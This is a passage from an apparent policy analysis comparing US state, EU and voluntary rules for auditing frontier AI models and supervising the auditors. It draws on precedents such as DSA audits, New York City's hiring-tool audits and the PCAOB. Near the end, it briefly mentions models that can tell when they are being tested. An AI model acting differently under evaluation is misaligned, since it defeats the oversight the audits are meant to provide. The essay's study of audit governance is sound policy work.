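The ban on "business" ties would make Accenture's position at Anthropic hard to defend in a covered audit. The ban on job talks would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if METR's assessment had been a covered audit. But that ban ends when the audit does. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have stopped auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months afterwards.

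The audit team must collectively have the skills the audit requires, including any specialised expertise. Its report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access, so a Californian auditor who got five days instead of twenty would have to disclose that.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence, competence and reporting requirements by following their own professional standards. Complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. This arrangement spares accountants a second set of rules, and their existing rules on independence are strict. Those rules also require competence, but an accountancy board may have trouble judging whether an accountant understood a test of an AI model's biology filter.

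Members of the public can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state agency in charge may investigate. After giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, it can remove the auditor from the register, which would end the auditor's covered work in California.

The second law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. A designated body may accept a fee at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the body must be operationally independent of the company. Each year, the body reports changes in its governance and funding that are relevant to its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending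 or ending a designation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports, incompetence or lapses in cybersecurity, among other reasons.

SB 813 doesn't oblige any developer to use these bodies, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version might have given developers a strong reason to use them. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the law as passed, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This change reduces demand for audits, but it also reduces demand for lenient ones, since a certificate that helps protect a developer in court is worth having however the developer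 obtained it.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require developers to be audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the act as following the same template as the California and Illinois laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws like New York's generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks, whereas Illinois adds independent verification.

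The rules in the two states that regulate auditing don't fit together well. Illinois will have audits a year before California has a register of auditors, and the Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to be on that register. If California removed a firm from its register in 2030, an Illinois developer could still hire the firm, as long as it met the Illinois tests of competence and independence.

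### The European Union: outside evaluators, with two exceptions

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. These duties have applied since August 2025. Companies may do the evaluations themselves or use outsiders.

The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further: its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

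The first of two exceptions is that a signatory doesn't need outsiders if its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model on the risk in question. The developer with the biology filter might rely on this for a smaller model that is weaker in biology. But the comparison depends partly on the developer's own tests, and a weak test could make a dangerous model look as safe as the earlier one.

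The second exception applies if the signatory looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but it could also reward a developer that offers terms too poor for anyone to accept. Under either exception, the developer must justify the missing evaluation in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of that report.

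The AI Act has a separate and stricter system for "high-risk" AI, such as some biometric identification and AI in medical devices. A notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority, must assess some of these systems before they go on sale. It must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its work. The rule on competitors closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1. If a notified body fails to meet its requirements, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

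Under EU law, general-purpose models don't need a notified body's approval merely because they are powerful. The EU therefore supervises the people who assess face-recognition systems more closely than the people who test whether a frontier model could help someone develop a pathogen.

### The White House accord compared with the laws

In the accord, the six companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and it lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor. An evaluator doesn't need agreed criteria and so need not conclude whether the company passed. One advantage of the accord is that it starts more than a year before the Illinois duty. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promise might break consumer protection law, but one that openly abandoned it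 would probably face only criticism.

Illinois lets developers comply with designated federal rules instead of its own Act, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's, so a voluntary promise is unlikely to qualify.

| Rule | Who must be audited or evaluated | Who may do it | Who sees the report | What can happen to a bad auditor | From when |
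|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | A competent third party with no financial interest | The public and the state, with redactions | No penalty in the Act | January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody under this law | Registered auditors without impairing ties | The auditee | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Bodies that the state designates as expert and independent | No publication rule for individual audits | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
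| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No rule on auditors | No audit report | No rule on auditors | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest models, with two exceptions | Qualified independent outside evaluators | The AI Office; perhaps a public summary | No licence to lose | Published July 2025 |
| EU rules on notified bodies | Some high-risk systems | Designated bodies, independent of provider and competitors | The provider; authorities can obtain the records | Restriction, suspension or loss of designation | August 2025 for the bodies; later for the systems |
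| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty | Signed September 2026 |

None of these rules has yet produced a series of frontier AI audits that anyone could study. Two older laws on other kinds of technology have required audits for several years, and both provide for little supervision of the auditors.

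### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits check whether companies meet duties such as assessing the risks that a platform's recommendation system creates. This is closer to auditing frontier AI than most audits are, because the auditor has to judge a company's assessment of risks that nobody can measure precisely.

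The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited during the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It needs proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skills. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Illinois's written rules require less.

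The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain any part it could not audit. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the platform must report what it has done about them or why it has refused. The European Commission receives the reports, and the public gets a version without confidential material. An AI law could easily copy the duty to respond to recommendations, which makes it harder for a company to ignore an unwelcome audit.

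Large accounting firms did most of the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had expected such firms to dominate. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, they reviewed the Digital Services Act, a similar British law and the emerging auditing industry. They warned that traditional auditors' habit of standardising could crowd out more ambitious methods, and that chains of subcontractors and tight deadlines could weaken any that remained. The paper analyses rules and incentives and didn't measure the quality of finished audits, so it identifies these risks but doesn't show whether they materialised.

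Another weakness is that the audit criteria can come from the company being audited. EU rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but it is tempting to start from them where the law is vague and nobody has a better benchmark. Illinois auditors will be in much the same position with a developer's framework.

The Commission can question auditors and fine those who mislead it, but no EU body licenses them for this work or routinely inspects their files. A platform can choose a firm with a reputation for leniency, as long as the firm meets the formal requirements.

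### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore comply with a poor score, which makes the audit close to a yearly evaluation required by law.

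Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules don't require auditors to hold any qualification.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

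Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study is small and relies on participants' accounts, but some participants had direct experience of the work.

The state comptroller then examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not court findings, but a gap that large suggests that the department was missing many violations.

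Frontier developers will have a harder time escaping notice than employers in New York. There are only a handful of them, and Illinois defines them by computing power and revenue, which leaves them less room to decide that the law doesn't apply. Illinois also requires them to file a yearly disclosure with the state from 2027. New York's experience is more relevant to the rules for auditors. New York set a test of independence, but it asked for no proof of skill and assigned nobody to check finished audits. Illinois has improved only on the proof of skill.

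### Three ways to supervise auditors

Suppose the firm auditing the biology filter accepts the safety team's result of 490 blocked questions out of 500 without trying any attacks itself. The developer is pleased with the tidy report.

An accreditation body would have checked the firm before the audit and at intervals afterwards, looking at its procedures and perhaps watching its staff at work. It might have noticed that the procedures didn't require new attacks, but it could easily have missed a rushed job by a firm with good procedures.

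A register like California's records who the auditors are and lets the state remove an auditor, but it depends heavily on complaints. The developer won't complain, and the public can't see the auditor's working papers. Employees of the audit firm might report misconduct, which is presumably why AB 1405 bans retaliation against those who do.

A public board can inspect auditors' work without waiting for a complaint. The best-known example is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Firms that audit listed companies must register with it. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 such companies, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board can fine a firm, restrict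 its work or bar it. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, and the US securities regulator appoints its members and approves its budget and standards.

In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious gap in the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. The figure for 2024 was 39%. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so these figures don't represent all audits. Still, they show that licensed professionals with a century of established methods often fall short, and that finding these failures requires inspecting the audit files.

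*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial like Gujarat's, but both suggest that auditors work harder when someone may check their work.

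### The case for an AI audit board, and the objections

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They hope this would combine public legitimacy with the speed of a private organisation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good audits and auditors are. These studies could start before any law passes.

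In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted documents. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations, review their results and suspend or revoke licences. The committee also describes a proposal in which Anthropic suggests exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

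The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case. The PCAOB can inspect only a fraction of the audits it oversees, but if the accord's six signatories each had one audit a year, an AI board could read every file. It could also compare them, and would soon notice if one auditor always allowed the model a single attempt at each problem while the others allowed a hundred. Developers and their auditors can't make that comparison because they don't see the confidential work of other developers and auditors.

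Critics worry that a board would lock in immature methods. If it had ruled in 2023 that a good audit consists of a set of test questions, auditors might still be using those questions on models that can tell when they are being tested. Auditors would have a reason to follow the approved method even when they knew a better one, because no inspector could fault them for it. Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to an early version of SB 813, which would have had a seven-person commission set standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts over many years. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill.

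The Chamber's argument is stronger against a board for all of AI than against one for a few frontier developers. Years of consensus-building would also be a poor fit for models that change every few months. A board could reduce this problem by varying how long its rules last. Rules on shareholdings, record-keeping and the disclosure of missing evidence could last for decades, while rules on testing methods could expire after a year unless the board renewed them. Auditors could use another method if they explained why it was better. California already requires its agency to review the criteria for verification organisations regularly, though it sets no expiry date.

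Capture is harder to prevent, because a board needs inspectors who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked for a developer or an evaluator or hope to. The PCAOB has had this problem even though it recruits from a much larger profession. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from people who had moved from the PCAOB to the firm or wanted to. The firm then reworked some of those audits, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle the case. In California, the working groups that advise on AI audit standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers bring knowledge the state lacks, but including them also gives the companies a say in how strictly auditors will examine them.

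These are good reasons to limit who may sit on the board and to fund it through a levy it doesn't have to negotiate with developers. They are weaker reasons not to have a board, because developers would have less influence over it than they already have over auditors they choose, pay and can replace. The board could start with the parts of an audit that don't depend on new science. An inspector doesn't need to settle how to measure a model's help to an attacker to find that an auditor owned shares in the developer, never asked for the failed tests or signed a conclusion that no one on the team was qualified to reach.
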